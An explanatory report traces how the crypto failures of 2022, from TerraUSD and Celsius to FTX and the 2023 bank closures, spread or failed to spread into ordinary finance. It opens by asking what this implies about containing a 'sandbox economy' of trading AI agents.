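# How far the crypto failures of 2022 spread into ordinary finance, and what that says about containing an economy of AI agents

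## What failed in 2022, and what tied crypto to ordinary finance?

Crypto-assets are privately issued digital tokens that depend on cryptography and a shared ledger, a record of ownership kept jointly by many computers. By late 2021 people could trade thousands of them, lend them at interest and borrow against them, often on platforms beyond the reach of bank supervisors. In 2022 a large part of this market failed. TerraUSD was an algorithmic stablecoin. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and TerraUSD was supposed to do this through a rule for swapping it against a second token, Luna, rather than through a reserve of dollars. In May, TerraUSD fell from a dollar to almost nothing in a few days. Celsius, which promised customers interest on tokens they deposited, stopped returning the tokens in June. The exchange FTX went bankrupt in November after a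 run, in which customers rush to withdraw because they fear that others will withdraw first. In March 2023, two American banks that served crypto firms, Silvergate and Signature, closed within days of each other.

The episode comes close to a natural test of whether a parallel economy, with its own currencies, lenders and exchanges, can fail without harming the main one. *Crypto shocks and retail losses* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2023), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the turmoil of 2022 had so far had "little discernible impact" on financial conditions outside crypto. The bulletin came out on 20 February 2023, sixteen days before the crypto-focused bank Silvergate announced its closure.

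The same question now arises about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and make deals with little human supervision. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its "permeability" is how far events inside it affect the outside economy, and the reverse. They argue that a perfectly sealed sandbox would be useless, so permeability is a matter of degree, and they suggest that a separate currency for agents might lower it. Crypto in 2022 had separate currencies but was still connected to the dollar economy. Applying its failures to AI agents is an inference, however, because the customers who rushed to withdraw from Celsius and FTX were people and firms. Tomašev and colleagues base their own warning on the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse usually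 attributed to automated trading programs.

### From the price peak to First Republic

Crypto prices peaked in November 2021. Bitcoin, the best-known token, had gone from $250 in August 2015 to $69,000. FSOC's *Report on Digital Asset Financial Stability Risks and Regulation* (2022) put the value of all crypto-assets at the peak at nearly $3 trillion, or about 1 per cent of the world's financial assets. (FSOC, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, brings together the heads of the main US financial regulators.)

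Most of the dates below come from two later studies. *A Retrospective on the Crypto Runs of 2022* (2023), from the Chicago Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, is the source for the crypto platforms and uses bankruptcy filings to reconstruct customers' withdrawals. *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023* (Kelly and Rose, 2025) is the source for the banks.

| Date | Event | Source |
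|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Bitcoin reaches $69,000 and the crypto market peaks | Cornelli and colleagues |
| 8 May 2022 | TerraUSD and Luna start to collapse | Cornelli and colleagues |
| 9–20 May 2022 | Customers pull 20% of their funds from Celsius and 14% from Voyager Digital, another crypto platform | Chicago Fed |
| June 2022 | Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund in debt to several crypto lenders, fails | Chicago Fed |
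| 12 June 2022 | Celsius freezes withdrawals; it files for bankruptcy on 13 July, owing 542,333 customers | Chicago Fed |
| 1 July 2022 | Voyager freezes withdrawals; it files on 5 July, owing 975,521 customers | Chicago Fed |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy, owing 1.87 million customers, after a run that took out $7.8 billion | Chicago Fed |
| 28 November 2022 | BlockFi, a crypto lender, files for bankruptcy | Chicago Fed |
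| 19 January 2023 | Genesis, another lender, files for bankruptcy | Chicago Fed |
| 8 March 2023 | Silvergate Bank ($11 billion in assets) announces that it will wind itself up | Kelly and Rose |
| 10 March 2023 | Regulators close Silicon Valley Bank ($209 billion), a bank for technology start-ups and their investors | Kelly and Rose |
| 12 March 2023 | Regulators seize Signature Bank ($110 billion) | Kelly and Rose |
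| 1 May 2023 | Regulators seize First Republic Bank ($213 billion) and sell it to JPMorgan | Kelly and Rose |

Silvergate does not appear on the official US list of failed banks, because it closed itself before any regulator stepped in. Kelly and Rose still count it as the first failure, which seems reasonable for a bank that could not go on. It was by far the smallest of the four, with about 2 per cent of their combined assets. On 12 March the authorities invoked the systemic risk exception for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. This US legal power allows them to protect all depositors of a failed bank when its failure threatens the wider system.

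Cornelli and colleagues estimate that over $1.8 trillion of crypto value disappeared. Over $450 billion of it was lost in May and June 2022, in the turmoil after Terra's collapse, and another $200 billion after FTX's bankruptcy. Together, those two episodes account for little more than a third of the total. The rest was lost in a longer decline, most of which happened before FTX failed. The market had already shrunk to about $900 billion in July 2022, according to FSOC.

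These figures are changes in market value, which is each token's latest price times the number of tokens in existence, rather than money that investors had paid in. Someone who bought bitcoin in 2015 and held it through 2022, when it lost around three quarters of its price, was still far ahead. So the $1.8 trillion overstates how much of their own money investors lost. It is also a poor guide to contagion, the spread of financial distress from one firm or market to others that were otherwise sound. Losing a trillion dollars of paper gains may bankrupt no one, but a much smaller loss can cause bankruptcies if the holders had borrowed against what they lost or promised it to somebody else.

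### How a bank can run out of money

The damage outside crypto showed up at banks. A bank gets most of its money from depositors, who can withdraw it at any time, and puts it into loans and bonds that run for years. It profits when these earn more than the deposits cost, but it doesn't keep enough cash to repay every depositor at once. The FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform*, written after the bank failures of March 2023, identifies the mismatch between on-demand deposits and long-term assets as the basic reason banks are vulnerable to runs.

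The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees deposits up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Customers below the limit lose nothing if the bank fails, so, as the FDIC notes, they have little incentive to withdraw their money. Any amount above the limit is uninsured, and a company that pays its staff and suppliers from one account can easily have millions of dollars in uninsured deposits. Staying is safe for an uninsured depositor only if the others stay too, because the last to withdraw may not get everything back. The St. Louis Fed's *The FDIC Studies Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023) concludes that a run can therefore be self-fulfilling, and that a mere rumour of trouble can bring down a solvent bank.

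Rising interest rates made this worse in 2022 and 2023, by way of the bonds that banks held. Bond prices and interest rates move in opposite directions, and the SEC's *Interest rate risk*, a bulletin for investors from the US securities regulator, stresses that this is true even of US Treasury bonds. Take a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 that pays 1.5 per cent, or $15 a year. If rates rise so that new ten-year bonds pay 4 per cent, or $40 a year, no one will give $1,000 for the old one. Its price falls until a buyer earns 4 per cent on it too, which means discounting every future payment at that rate:

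price = 15/1.04 + 15/1.04² + … + 15/1.04¹⁰ + 1,000/1.04¹⁰ ≈ $797

An owner who waits ten years still receives the full $1,000. An owner who has to sell now loses a fifth.

An invented bank shows how the two weaknesses combine. It has made no bad loans and owns nothing riskier than government bonds. It has $100 million of deposits and $8 million of its owners' money, and it holds $10 million in cash and $98 million in bonds that would now sell for 80 cents on the dollar. As long as depositors stay, it can hold the bonds until they pay out in full. But if customers withdraw $40 million, the cash covers only the first $10 million. To raise the other $30 million, the bank has to sell bonds that cost it $37.5 million, and the $7.5 million loss uses up nearly all of the owners' money. Another $2 million of withdrawals uses up the rest. After that, every dollar paid to a depositor who leaves comes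 partly at the expense of those who remain, which gives them a reason to leave too.

### What connected the two systems

Crypto firms needed bank accounts to pay wages and rent and, above all, to hold the dollars that customers paid in or wanted back. The services that convert ordinary money into crypto and back, called on-ramps and off-ramps, ultimately rely on bank accounts. According to FSOC, a small number of banks supplied most of these accounts in the United States, and some of those banks specialised in doing so.

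Stablecoins also linked crypto to ordinary finance. Issuers other than Terra's generally claimed to hold reserves in bank deposits, government debt, and commercial paper (short-term company debt). All stablecoins together were worth about $157 billion in December 2021, up from $5.6 billion at the start of 2020, according to the *Assessment of Risks to Financial Stability from Crypto-assets* (2022) by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The December 2021 total was almost a fifth of the size of US prime money market funds, which are cash-like funds that buy much the same company debt.

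Crypto ownership was widespread, but holdings appeared to be small. FSOC cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 12 per cent of American adults had used or held crypto-assets in the past year. Among more than 1,500 venture capital funds, hedge funds and similar investors in one data set, only about fifteen held $1 billion or more in crypto in July 2022. At the end of 2020, five US insurers reported crypto holdings totalling $188 million, in an industry with roughly $7 trillion invested.

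Based on figures like these, FSOC called the links "relatively limited" in October 2022. The Financial Stability Board had reached much the same view that February, three months before Terra fell, but it had reservations. Authorities had large gaps in their data because many platforms reported to no regulator, and the Board noted that in the American subprime mortgage crisis a small known exposure had not meant a small risk.

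### Four routes across the boundary

The Financial Stability Board sorted the possible damage into four channels, which were the financial sector's exposures to crypto, investors' lost wealth, weakened confidence, and the use of crypto in payments. Payments mattered little in 2022 because hardly anyone relied on crypto to pay for things. Lost wealth can hurt an economy without passing through any bank if people who feel poorer spend less. A different division works better for following losses from one firm to another, because the Board's list has no separate category for a bank that holds crypto firms' deposits but lends them nothing.

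*Direct exposure* is what a bank or fund loses if a crypto firm or token it has lent to or invested in fails. For example, a bank that lends $50 million to a crypto exchange loses $40 million if the exchange goes bankrupt and the bank gets only $10 million back. Supervisors can measure this exposure from a bank's accounts, at least where the bank has to report. FSOC judged banks' holdings of crypto-assets to be very limited and thought it unlikely that a shock in crypto would cause banks losses through the links that existed at the time. Other financial firms had more at stake. In February 2022, after thieves stole tokens from Wormhole, a service for moving crypto between ledgers, a high-frequency trading firm put in $320 million to cover the losses of Wormhole's users.

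A bank with no direct exposure to crypto firms can still be in danger through *funding dependence*, its reliance on their deposits. Imagine a bank that gets half of its deposits from exchanges and has lent them nothing. Token prices crash, the exchanges' customers cash out, and the exchanges empty their accounts at the bank within a week. An inspector who looked only for loans to crypto firms would miss this risk, because the bank owes the money. FSOC mentioned "some liquidity risks" from such deposits in its October 2022 report. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators gave a full warning on 23 February 2023, in *Agencies issue joint statement on liquidity risks resulting from crypto-asset market vulnerabilities* (2023). That was more than three months after FTX failed and thirteen days before Silvergate announced that it would wind down. The passages quoted in Reg Report's *Statement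 raises red flags over ‘liquidity risks’ of deposits from crypto-related firms* (2023) explain why these deposits can leave quickly. Deposits that back a stablecoin last only as long as its holders trust it. Deposits that a crypto firm places for its customers can rise and fall with those customers' mood, especially if the firm has misled them about whether deposit insurance covers them.

*Forced sales* can hurt firms that have no dealings with crypto. A firm that must meet withdrawals sells assets quickly, often at a loss, which pushes down their price for other holders. For example, a stablecoin issuer might sell $40 billion of commercial paper in two days to repay its holders, causing losses at a money market fund that owns the same paper. Research cited by FSOC found a faint sign of this link in calmer times, when growth in the big stablecoins seemed to lower the interest rate on commercial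 paper. If buying moves the market, hurried selling should move it more. The seller need not be a crypto firm. The Financial Stability Board pointed to investors who lose on a crypto bet made with borrowed money and sell shares or bonds to meet a margin call, the lender's demand for more collateral.

The last route is *loss of confidence* in firms that resemble the failed one, even if they share no contract or asset with it. For example, a bank known for its crypto customers closes on a Wednesday, and by Friday depositors are leaving a second bank with similar customers, before any of them has read its accounts. An uninsured depositor who cannot tell whether the second bank is sound loses little by moving the money and may lose a great deal by waiting, so the resemblance is enough reason to leave. This route is the hardest of the four to measure in advance because it depends on which banks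 depositors think of together.

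## How did one failure lead to the next inside crypto?

Anyone could swap one TerraUSD (UST) for a dollar's worth of Luna, at the latest market price, through a program on Terra's ledger that destroyed the UST and created the Luna. The program also worked in reverse, turning a dollar's worth of Luna into one new UST. When UST slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for a dollar's worth of Luna, sell the Luna and keep two cents, minus a fee. The purchase pushed the price of UST up, and the swap took one UST out of circulation. When UST rose above a dollar, the opposite trade brought it back down.

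The swap fixed the dollar value of the Luna that a holder received, but not the number of coins. At a Luna price of $80, redeeming $1 billion of UST creates 12.5 million new Luna. At $1, it creates 1 billion. People who redeem because they want dollars sell their new Luna at once, which lowers its price, so the next redemptions create even more Luna and push the price down further. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) traced the collapse through the transactions on Terra's public ledger. It found that between 11 and 13 May 2022 the number of Luna rose from less than 1 billion to 5.89 trillion, and the price ended at about a millionth of a dollar.

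A little algebra shows where the promise breaks. Suppose that N Luna exist, that holders own U dollars of UST, and that buyers think the whole Terra system is worth V dollars. If everyone swaps UST for Luna at a price p, the number of Luna rises to N + U/p, and together they are worth V:

p × (N + U/p) = V, so p = (V − U)/N

About 18.5 billion UST existed just before the crash. This example assumes a round 500 million Luna. If the system is worth $40 billion, each Luna is worth $43. If the system is worth $20 billion, each Luna is worth $3, so halving the system's value cuts Luna's price by 93 per cent. At $18.5 billion, Luna is worth nothing, and below that, UST holders cannot all get a dollar per coin.

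Liu and colleagues note that the swaps need not have moved Luna's price if traders had understood that UST was a claim on Luna's value, because the price would already have reflected future swaps. But discussions on social media suggest that many traders valued Luna separately from UST, though they did watch whether Luna's total value exceeded UST's. The margin was about $4 billion on 7 May and disappeared on the evening of 9 May, just as UST fell to 75 cents.

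### Anchor and the first to leave

People held so much UST mainly because of Anchor, a lending program on Terra's ledger that paid 19.5 per cent a year on UST deposits. Comparable programs on Ethereum, another ledger, paid 2 to 3 per cent on the leading stablecoins. About 12 billion of the 18.5 billion UST sat in Anchor. Borrowers paid Anchor far too little to cover the interest it owed depositors. Liu and colleagues found that borrowing always cost less than depositing earned, after counting the tokens that Anchor gave borrowers as a reward. Many users therefore borrowed from Anchor and deposited the money straight back. Such loans made up 20 to 60 per cent of the total.

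Terraform Labs (the company behind Terra) and a foundation linked to it covered the gap with $71 million in July 2021 and $510 million in February 2022. Both times they raised the money by turning Luna into new UST, so they paid the interest on the debt by issuing more debt. By April 2022 the subsidy cost $6 million a day. In March, Anchor's token holders had voted to let the interest rate fall gradually from 1 May, and during April more depositors left and fewer joined.

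On 7 May, two wallets withdrew about 400 million UST, roughly 3 per cent of Anchor's deposits. Liu and colleagues repeat a social media allegation that the wallets belonged to the trading firm Jane Street and to Celsius, but consider it unlikely that any single party engineered the crash. Other large holders could see the withdrawals on the ledger and followed. Terraform Labs and the foundation spent about $2.5 billion of reserves, nearly all of it bitcoin, buying UST and Luna. A similar defence had worked a year earlier, when there was far less UST to defend. According to a lawsuit by the US securities regulator, a trading firm had also helped that year by buying UST without the market's knowledge. Holders had taken that recovery as evidence that the design was sound.

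The biggest depositors got out first. By the end of 12 May, addresses with more than 10 million UST in Anchor had withdrawn almost everything. Those with 1,000 to 10,000 UST started withdrawing nearly two days later and still had about half their money in Anchor. The smallest depositors, with under 1,000 UST, were on average still adding money until 10 May, some of them apparently hoping for a bargain. On average, addresses in the top group lost 26 per cent of their holdings and those in the bottom group lost 76 per cent. The ledger was public, but few small depositors could interpret it in time. Uhlig, an economist who modelled the same run, found that most UST holders swapped their tokens only once the swap was rather likely to be suspended.

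### Did Three Arrows bring down Celsius?

The hedge fund Three Arrows Capital lost money in Terra's collapse because it had invested in Terra's tokens, UST and Luna. Crumpler's *Affidavit* (2022), a sworn statement by one of the fund's two liquidators, puts those holdings at about $600 million just before the collapse. It cites press reports that the fund had more than $3 billion of assets in April, so Terra may have cost it a fifth of them. Much of the rest was in other tokens whose prices were also falling, and the fund had borrowed heavily.

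Celsius lent or invested its customers' tokens to earn more than the interest it paid them. It had put about $935 million into UST and Anchor, according to the Chicago Fed. But *Final Report of Shoba Pillay, Examiner* (2023), from an investigation ordered by the bankruptcy court, found that Celsius got out with a loss of only $30 million. Customer withdrawals did more damage, with $2.1 billion taken out between 9 and 24 May and less than $0.7 billion deposited.

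The dates in the court documents don't fit well with the Chicago Fed's description of the June run on Celsius as a reaction to the collapse of Three Arrows. Customers withdrew 10 per cent of their funds from Celsius between 9 and 12 June, and it froze withdrawals on the evening of the 12th. According to Crumpler, Three Arrows stopped responding to its creditors from about the middle of June. Fortune (2022) also places the lenders' reports of missed margin calls in mid-June. Newspapers reported on 17 June that Three Arrows had missed margin calls, and a court in the British Virgin Islands put it into liquidation on 27 June.

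The loan to Three Arrows was also too small for its loss to have emptied Celsius. It was $75 million, little more than 1 per cent of the nearly $6 billion that Celsius owed its customers before the June run. Some large customers may have heard of trouble at Three Arrows before 12 June, and the fund's court papers don't give enough detail about its margin calls to rule this out. Even so, Celsius froze withdrawals before Three Arrows failed publicly, and for reasons of its own. There is also no good evidence that the freeze caused the fund's failure, because Three Arrows had lost its Terra holdings a month before. Most likely, Terra's collapse and falling token prices weakened both firms.

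Pillay dates the serious problems at Celsius to 2020 at the latest. The company pledged customers' bitcoin and ether (Ethereum's main token) as collateral for loans in stablecoins, and spent some of the borrowed money on running costs. It also sold customers' coins to buy its own token, CEL, which it paid out as interest. In early 2021 it found that it held fewer bitcoin and ether than it owed. The cost of closing such a gap rises with the price of the coins. A lender that is 100 bitcoin short needs $1 million to buy them at $10,000 a coin, and $6 million at $60,000. Celsius borrowed more stablecoins to buy the missing coins, and pledged more customer coins as collateral. By its own calculation in spring 2022, it had run up $1.7 billion of losses and expenses, $700 million of which it had covered by selling shares.

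A Celsius board document from 2 May 2022, five days before the run on Terra, described the company's capital as "near zero". Its internal stress test assumed that token prices would fall by 40 or 50 per cent and customers would withdraw a fifth of their money. When Celsius failed the test on 11 May, its rules required it to stop investing the affected coins. Instead, it adopted a milder test, which it failed within weeks. By 27 May, the bitcoin it could access within a week covered 28 per cent of what it owed in bitcoin, and the ether covered less than 20 per cent of what it owed in ether. On 10 June its chief executive, Alex Mashinsky, was still telling customers that Celsius had billions in liquidity.

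Customers with large accounts again withdrew their money faster. The Chicago Fed calculates that at the height of the June run, customers with more than $500,000 at Celsius were withdrawing 5 per cent of their money a day, compared with about 3 per cent for those with less than $67,000.

### The lenders behind Three Arrows

Three Arrows owed $3.5 billion to about 27 crypto firms, according to court filings reported by the news site Blockworks. Four of the five platforms that later went bankrupt had lent to Three Arrows. The table also includes two loans that Celsius had taken, to show that a crypto firm could lend to one firm and borrow from another.

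| Lender | Borrower | Loan | Collateral | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | Three Arrows | $2.4 billion | Covered part of the loan; Genesis sold it after a missed margin call | Chicago Fed; Blockworks |
| BlockFi | Three Arrows | $1 billion | Some; BlockFi began selling the fund's holdings in June | Chicago Fed; Fortune |
| Voyager | Three Arrows | 15,250 bitcoin and $350 million in stablecoins, together about $680 million | None | Chicago Fed |
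| Celsius | Three Arrows | $75 million | None | Chicago Fed |
| Tether, a stablecoin issuer | Celsius | $1.4 billion (December 2021) | $2 billion of crypto | Pillay |
| FTX | Celsius | $1.5 billion (April 2022) | Celsius kept over $2.5 billion of assets on FTX | Pillay |

Voyager was the most exposed to Three Arrows for its size. Its loan to the fund equalled about a fifth of what it owed customers, and it held no collateral to sell when the fund stopped paying. Customers had started withdrawing before then, on 12 June, the day Celsius froze withdrawals. The two firms' troubles were largely separate, so the first wave of withdrawals came from customers losing confidence in Voyager because it resembled Celsius.

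Voyager's shares fell by over 60 per cent on 22 June, the day the loan became public (Locke, *Crypto broker Voyager's stock craters 60% after disclosure*, 2022). Five days later Voyager declared Three Arrows in default (Locke, *Voyager Digital issues default notice to Three Arrows Capital*, 2022). In the three weeks to 2 July, customers withdrew $1.25 billion, or 39 per cent of their funds. They had started withdrawing because they guessed that Voyager resembled firms already in trouble, and the loan then gave them a solid reason to do so.

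BlockFi and Genesis survived the summer, but BlockFi lost $4.4 billion to withdrawals between January and May 2022 and another $3.3 billion between June and November. Genesis still had a large loss after it sold the collateral. Its parent company, Digital Currency Group, lent it money and filed a $1.2 billion claim against Three Arrows, which suggests that the parent had taken on much of the loss. In July a spokesperson for the group said that Genesis was well-capitalised and had no remaining exposure to the fund, according to The Block's *Three Arrows Capital creditors lent bankrupt fund $3.5 billion, court documents show*. Moving a loss from a subsidiary to its parent keeps it within the same group, and Genesis filed for bankruptcy six months later.

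### FTX, the rescuer that failed

After June, FTX looked like the strongest firm in crypto. It invested in BlockFi and obtained the right to buy it. Alameda Research, a trading firm co-founded by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave Voyager a credit line, but Voyager still went bankrupt. Celsius had also sought a rescue from FTX, and its representatives met Bankman-Fried on 12 June, hours before the freeze. Celsius's finance chief later told Pillay that the company had needed $1 billion to $2 billion, but the two sides never reached a deal.

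Alameda and Three Arrows had both borrowed more from Celsius than its limits allowed, according to The Block's *Highlights from the court report detailing Celsius' Ponzi-like downfall*. Alameda also held 311 million UST in Anchor when Terra collapsed. Liu and colleagues found that it converted more UST into Luna than any other Anchor depositor. Most depositors avoided converting because they could not be sure what price they would get for the Luna, but Alameda could sell on FTX, where it had favourable access.

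In early November, concern spread about how much of Alameda's wealth was in FTT, a token that FTX itself had issued. The run on FTX began on 6 November. Customers withdrew 37 per cent of their funds in six days, nearly all of it within two days. On the worst day alone, they withdrew a quarter of their funds. Bankman-Fried said that FTX had kept enough cash and liquid tokens to cover 24 days of average withdrawals, but that this covered only 80 per cent of the worst day. FTX had also used customers' money for other purposes. In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers and Alameda's lenders.

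The firms that had survived the summer now failed too. Genesis's customers withdrew 21 per cent of their funds between 7 and 15 November, and it froze withdrawals on the 16th. BlockFi froze on 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. By then it owed customers only about $1.4 billion, but it had been relying heavily on FTX to recover.

### What made the inside so fragile

Several of these firms relied on tokens that their own group had issued. Such a token makes poor collateral because it loses value when the lender needs it. Suppose a firm borrows $100 million against $150 million of its own token. The loan looks safe while people trust the firm. Once they doubt it, the token may lose 80 per cent of its value, leaving the lender with $30 million of collateral and a borrower that can't pay. UST was a public version of this loan, with Luna as the collateral. Celsius lent to customers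 against its own token, CEL, and in May 2022 Mashinsky rejected a proposal to end the practice because ending it would damage trust. Celsius had spent about $375 million buying CEL, some of it from its own staff. One employee complained in an internal message that the company was using customers' stablecoins "to pay for employees worthless CEL". Ledger Insights' *Crypto lender Celsius propped up token price with user funds* likens CEL's role to that of FTT at FTX.

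These losses turned into runs because each platform had promised to return customers' tokens on demand but had tied them up elsewhere. By December 2021 Celsius had pledged 28 per cent of its assets, more than $6.7 billion, as collateral for its own borrowing. To return a pledged bitcoin to a customer, Celsius first had to repay the stablecoins it had borrowed against that bitcoin, and it no longer had enough stablecoins to do so. Customers who suspected a shortfall were best off withdrawing early, like uninsured depositors at a bank.

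The same few firms lent to one another, often with little protection. By June 2021, a third of Celsius's loans to institutions had no collateral and over half had too little, according to Pillay's findings as reported in The Block's *Celsius failed to report $800 million in losses*. A lender could spread its money over a dozen borrowers and still lose on many of them at once, because they held similar tokens and owed money to each other. No central bank stood behind crypto lenders, and their rescuers were other crypto firms. When FTX helped BlockFi in the summer of 2022, BlockFi's survival came to depend on FTX's.

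This closed circle also determined who bore the losses. The losses on Three Arrows' debts fell on other crypto firms, which had raised most of their money from customers, not banks. Lenders with good collateral could protect themselves. Between 10 and 13 June, around the time it froze its customers' accounts, Celsius repaid 83 per cent of its stablecoin loans from institutions to recover more than $1 billion of pledged coins. The customers had no collateral. They were still owed about $24 billion, spread over some 4.3 million claims, after subtracting withdrawals in each platform's final run from the Chicago Fed's estimates of what the five platforms had owed beforehand. Their eventual losses depend on what the bankruptcy courts recover. Apart from investors who had bought shares in these firms, customers and the other crypto lenders bore most of the damage from the failures themselves.

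## How much of the damage reached markets, funds and households?

Customers of the five bankrupt platforms were still owed an average of roughly $5,600 per claim. Many more people lost money because their tokens fell in price, whether or not their platform failed. Nobody keeps a register of what they paid, so Cornelli and colleagues estimated their losses using data on phone app activity. They collected daily data on more than 200 crypto exchange apps in 95 countries, from August 2015 to mid-December 2022. The average number of daily users rose from about 100,000 to more than 30 million.

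New users tended to arrive about two months after a rise in bitcoin's price. Almost three quarters of all users downloaded their app when a bitcoin cost more than $20,000, and by December 2022 it cost about $17,000. To estimate losses, Cornelli and colleagues simulated users who bought $100 of bitcoin every month, starting in the month they downloaded the app. The median simulated user had invested $900 by December 2022 and lost $431 of it. In nearly every country, most users probably lost money.

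Buying in instalments reduced the loss but did not prevent it. Someone who bought $100 of bitcoin at $60,000, again at $40,000 and again at $20,000 would have spent $300 on about 0.0092 bitcoin. At $17,000 a coin, that would be worth $156, a loss of 48 per cent.

The estimate fits a typical latecomer who bought bitcoin and held it, but real users did not all behave like the simulated ones. Some sold near the top in 2021 and may have made a good profit. Some downloaded an app and never traded. Others bought different tokens, and a user who bought Luna in April 2022 lost everything. A loss of $431 is also a greater hardship in India or Pakistan, two of the emerging economies where the results were worse, than in Ireland.

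Cornelli and colleagues also argue that large investors got out at the expense of small ones. After both the Terra and the FTX collapse, balances fell at addresses with more than 1,000 bitcoin and rose at addresses with less than one. The changes over the following days were small, at most about 2 per cent of each group's holdings, and they have another possible explanation. An exchange keeps many customers' coins in a few very large addresses. When customers move their coins to their own addresses, the large balances shrink and the small ones grow, even though nobody has sold anything. FTX's failure gave customers of every exchange a good reason to do this. Terra's ledger and Celsius's accounts provide better evidence, because investigators could follow actual withdrawals and found that large holders left faster.

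Crypto losses probably had little effect on total household spending, although many households owned crypto. In the euro area about one in ten did, according to a European Central Bank (ECB) survey reported in FX Empire's *One in ten euro zone households owns crypto assets*. A common rule of thumb is that people spend 3 to 5 cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. Even if households had owned every token and cut their spending by 10 cents for each dollar of the $1.8 trillion that disappeared, spending would have fallen by $180 billion, less than 0.2 per cent of the world's yearly output of about $100 trillion. The real effect was probably much smaller, because funds and companies owned some of the tokens and many holders had never spent as if their paper gains would last. People with savings locked up at Celsius or Voyager must have cut back far more than the average holder.

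### Funds and listed companies

Pension and sovereign funds lost money too, mostly because they had bought shares in crypto companies. Temasek, an investment company owned by Singapore's government, wrote off a $275 million stake in FTX, which it put at 0.09 per cent of its portfolio. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had invested $95 million in FTX, less than 0.05 per cent of its assets. The Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, which manages public pensions in Quebec, wrote off $150 million in Celsius. Its whole portfolio lost 7.9 per cent in the first half of 2022, mainly because shares and bonds fell, a loss more than a hundred times as large as its Celsius loss.

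Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, also took large losses after both collapses, as Cornelli and colleagues note. Sequoia Capital marked its FTX investment of more than $200 million down to zero. Such funds expect many of their companies to fail. A fund that buys shares with its own money can lose only what it paid, so these losses gave the funds no reason to sell other assets quickly.

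Publicly traded companies suffered more if crypto was their main business. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, lost $2.6 billion in 2022, and its share price fell by 86 per cent. MicroStrategy, a software company that had borrowed money to buy bitcoin, wrote down its holdings by about $1.3 billion. The Financial Stability Board's *Promoting Global Financial Stability* (2022) named such companies as a possible source of further trouble. Both Coinbase and MicroStrategy survived the year, and their shareholders bore the losses.

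### A test across countries

Losses of this size could still have done wider harm by frightening investors or making lenders more cautious. Cornelli and colleagues tested whether countries with more crypto users fared worse. They measured crypto use as the average number of daily exchange-app users per 100,000 people in each country's highest month between January 2021 and June 2022. They compared this with the change in each country's share prices over seven days after Terra collapsed, and again after FTX did. They repeated the comparison with an index of financial conditions, which combines measures such as borrowing costs and share prices. They found at best a weak correlation in both episodes and on both measures.

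Comparisons of this kind fit a straight line through the countries:

change in share prices = a + b × crypto users + other influences

Here *a* is the change common to all countries, and *b* is the extra change that goes with having more crypto users. The test was about *b*. If the failure of FTX had knocked 2 per cent off share prices in every country, *a* would have been −2 and *b* would still have been zero. The method therefore misses damage that reaches all countries equally through world markets, and detects only damage that is worse where more local people lost money on crypto.

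App use is also a rough substitute for losses. Suppose that in one country 1,000 of every 100,000 people use an app and lose $50 each, while in another 200 of every 100,000 do and lose $5,000 each. The first country has five times as many users per resident, but the second loses twenty times as much money per resident. Errors like this tend to flatten the fitted line, so a real effect can look weak or disappear. The measure also leaves out losses at funds and companies.

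The comparison covered few countries because each needed a share index or a financial conditions index to be included. Cornelli and colleagues also replaced values beyond the 5th and 95th percentiles with less extreme ones. This routine step keeps one unusual country from deciding the result, but that country may be the one that matters in a search for contagion.

A seven-day test can detect a panic, but contagion within crypto often took longer. Celsius froze withdrawals five weeks after Terra began to collapse, and Genesis filed for bankruptcy ten weeks after FTX did. The test would have missed both, even though these firms were much more closely tied to crypto than any national stock market was.

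Other news also moved world markets during those weeks. On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the main US share index rose by 5.5 per cent because inflation had come in lower than expected. An equal rise in every country would not distort the slope of the line, but countries with many crypto users, such as Australia, Canada and Singapore, also tend to have large financial sectors, and their markets may react differently to American inflation figures. Two short episodes are too few to separate the effect of the crypto failures from the effect of other news.

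The test still gives good reason to doubt that crypto losses caused a large, immediate fall in share prices in the countries where most people had lost money. It is much weaker evidence about slower damage or damage confined to a few firms.

### Why shares fell in the same year

Shares and crypto both fell heavily in 2022, but that does not by itself show contagion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2022) found that the main US and euro-area share indices fell by between 10 and 20 per cent from the start of the year to December. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) calculated in January 2022 that the correlation between the daily moves of bitcoin and the main US share index had risen from 0.01 in 2017–2019 to 0.36 in 2020–2021. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means the two move in lockstep. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so even in 2020–2021 share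 movements accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation in bitcoin's daily moves.

Two prices can move together because a third thing drives both of them. A simple model has three ingredients. R is a change in investors' willingness to take risks, B is news that concerns only bitcoin, and S is news that concerns only shares:

change in bitcoin = 3 × R + B

change in shares = R + S

If R is −5 per cent and there is no other news, bitcoin falls by 15 per cent and shares by 5 per cent, although neither has affected the other. If an exchange fails and nothing else happens, B might be −20 per cent, in which case bitcoin falls and shares do not move. For crypto to lower share prices, B would have to appear in the second equation too.

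The rise in interest rates was the most likely common cause of the falls in crypto and share prices in 2022. The US central bank raised its main rate by three percentage points in six months, which the Bank of England describes as the fastest such rise in over four decades. When a government bond pays 4 per cent, fewer people want a token that pays nothing and has value only if someone else will buy it later. Higher rates also make companies' future profits worth less today, which lowers share prices. According to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2022* (2022), shares and bonds around the world had been falling together since the start of the year, and prices across many kinds of assets were moving together unusually strongly. The Financial Stability Board blamed the crypto losses of May and June partly on the worsening economy and a general retreat from risk, and partly on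 the failures within crypto.

The order of events fits this explanation. Crypto prices had been falling since November 2021, and shares since January 2022, well before the run on Terra in May. The week of FTX's failure is stronger evidence, because the collapse was major news that concerned crypto alone. Bitcoin fell more than 20 per cent within days, but US shares had their best day in over two years that same week.

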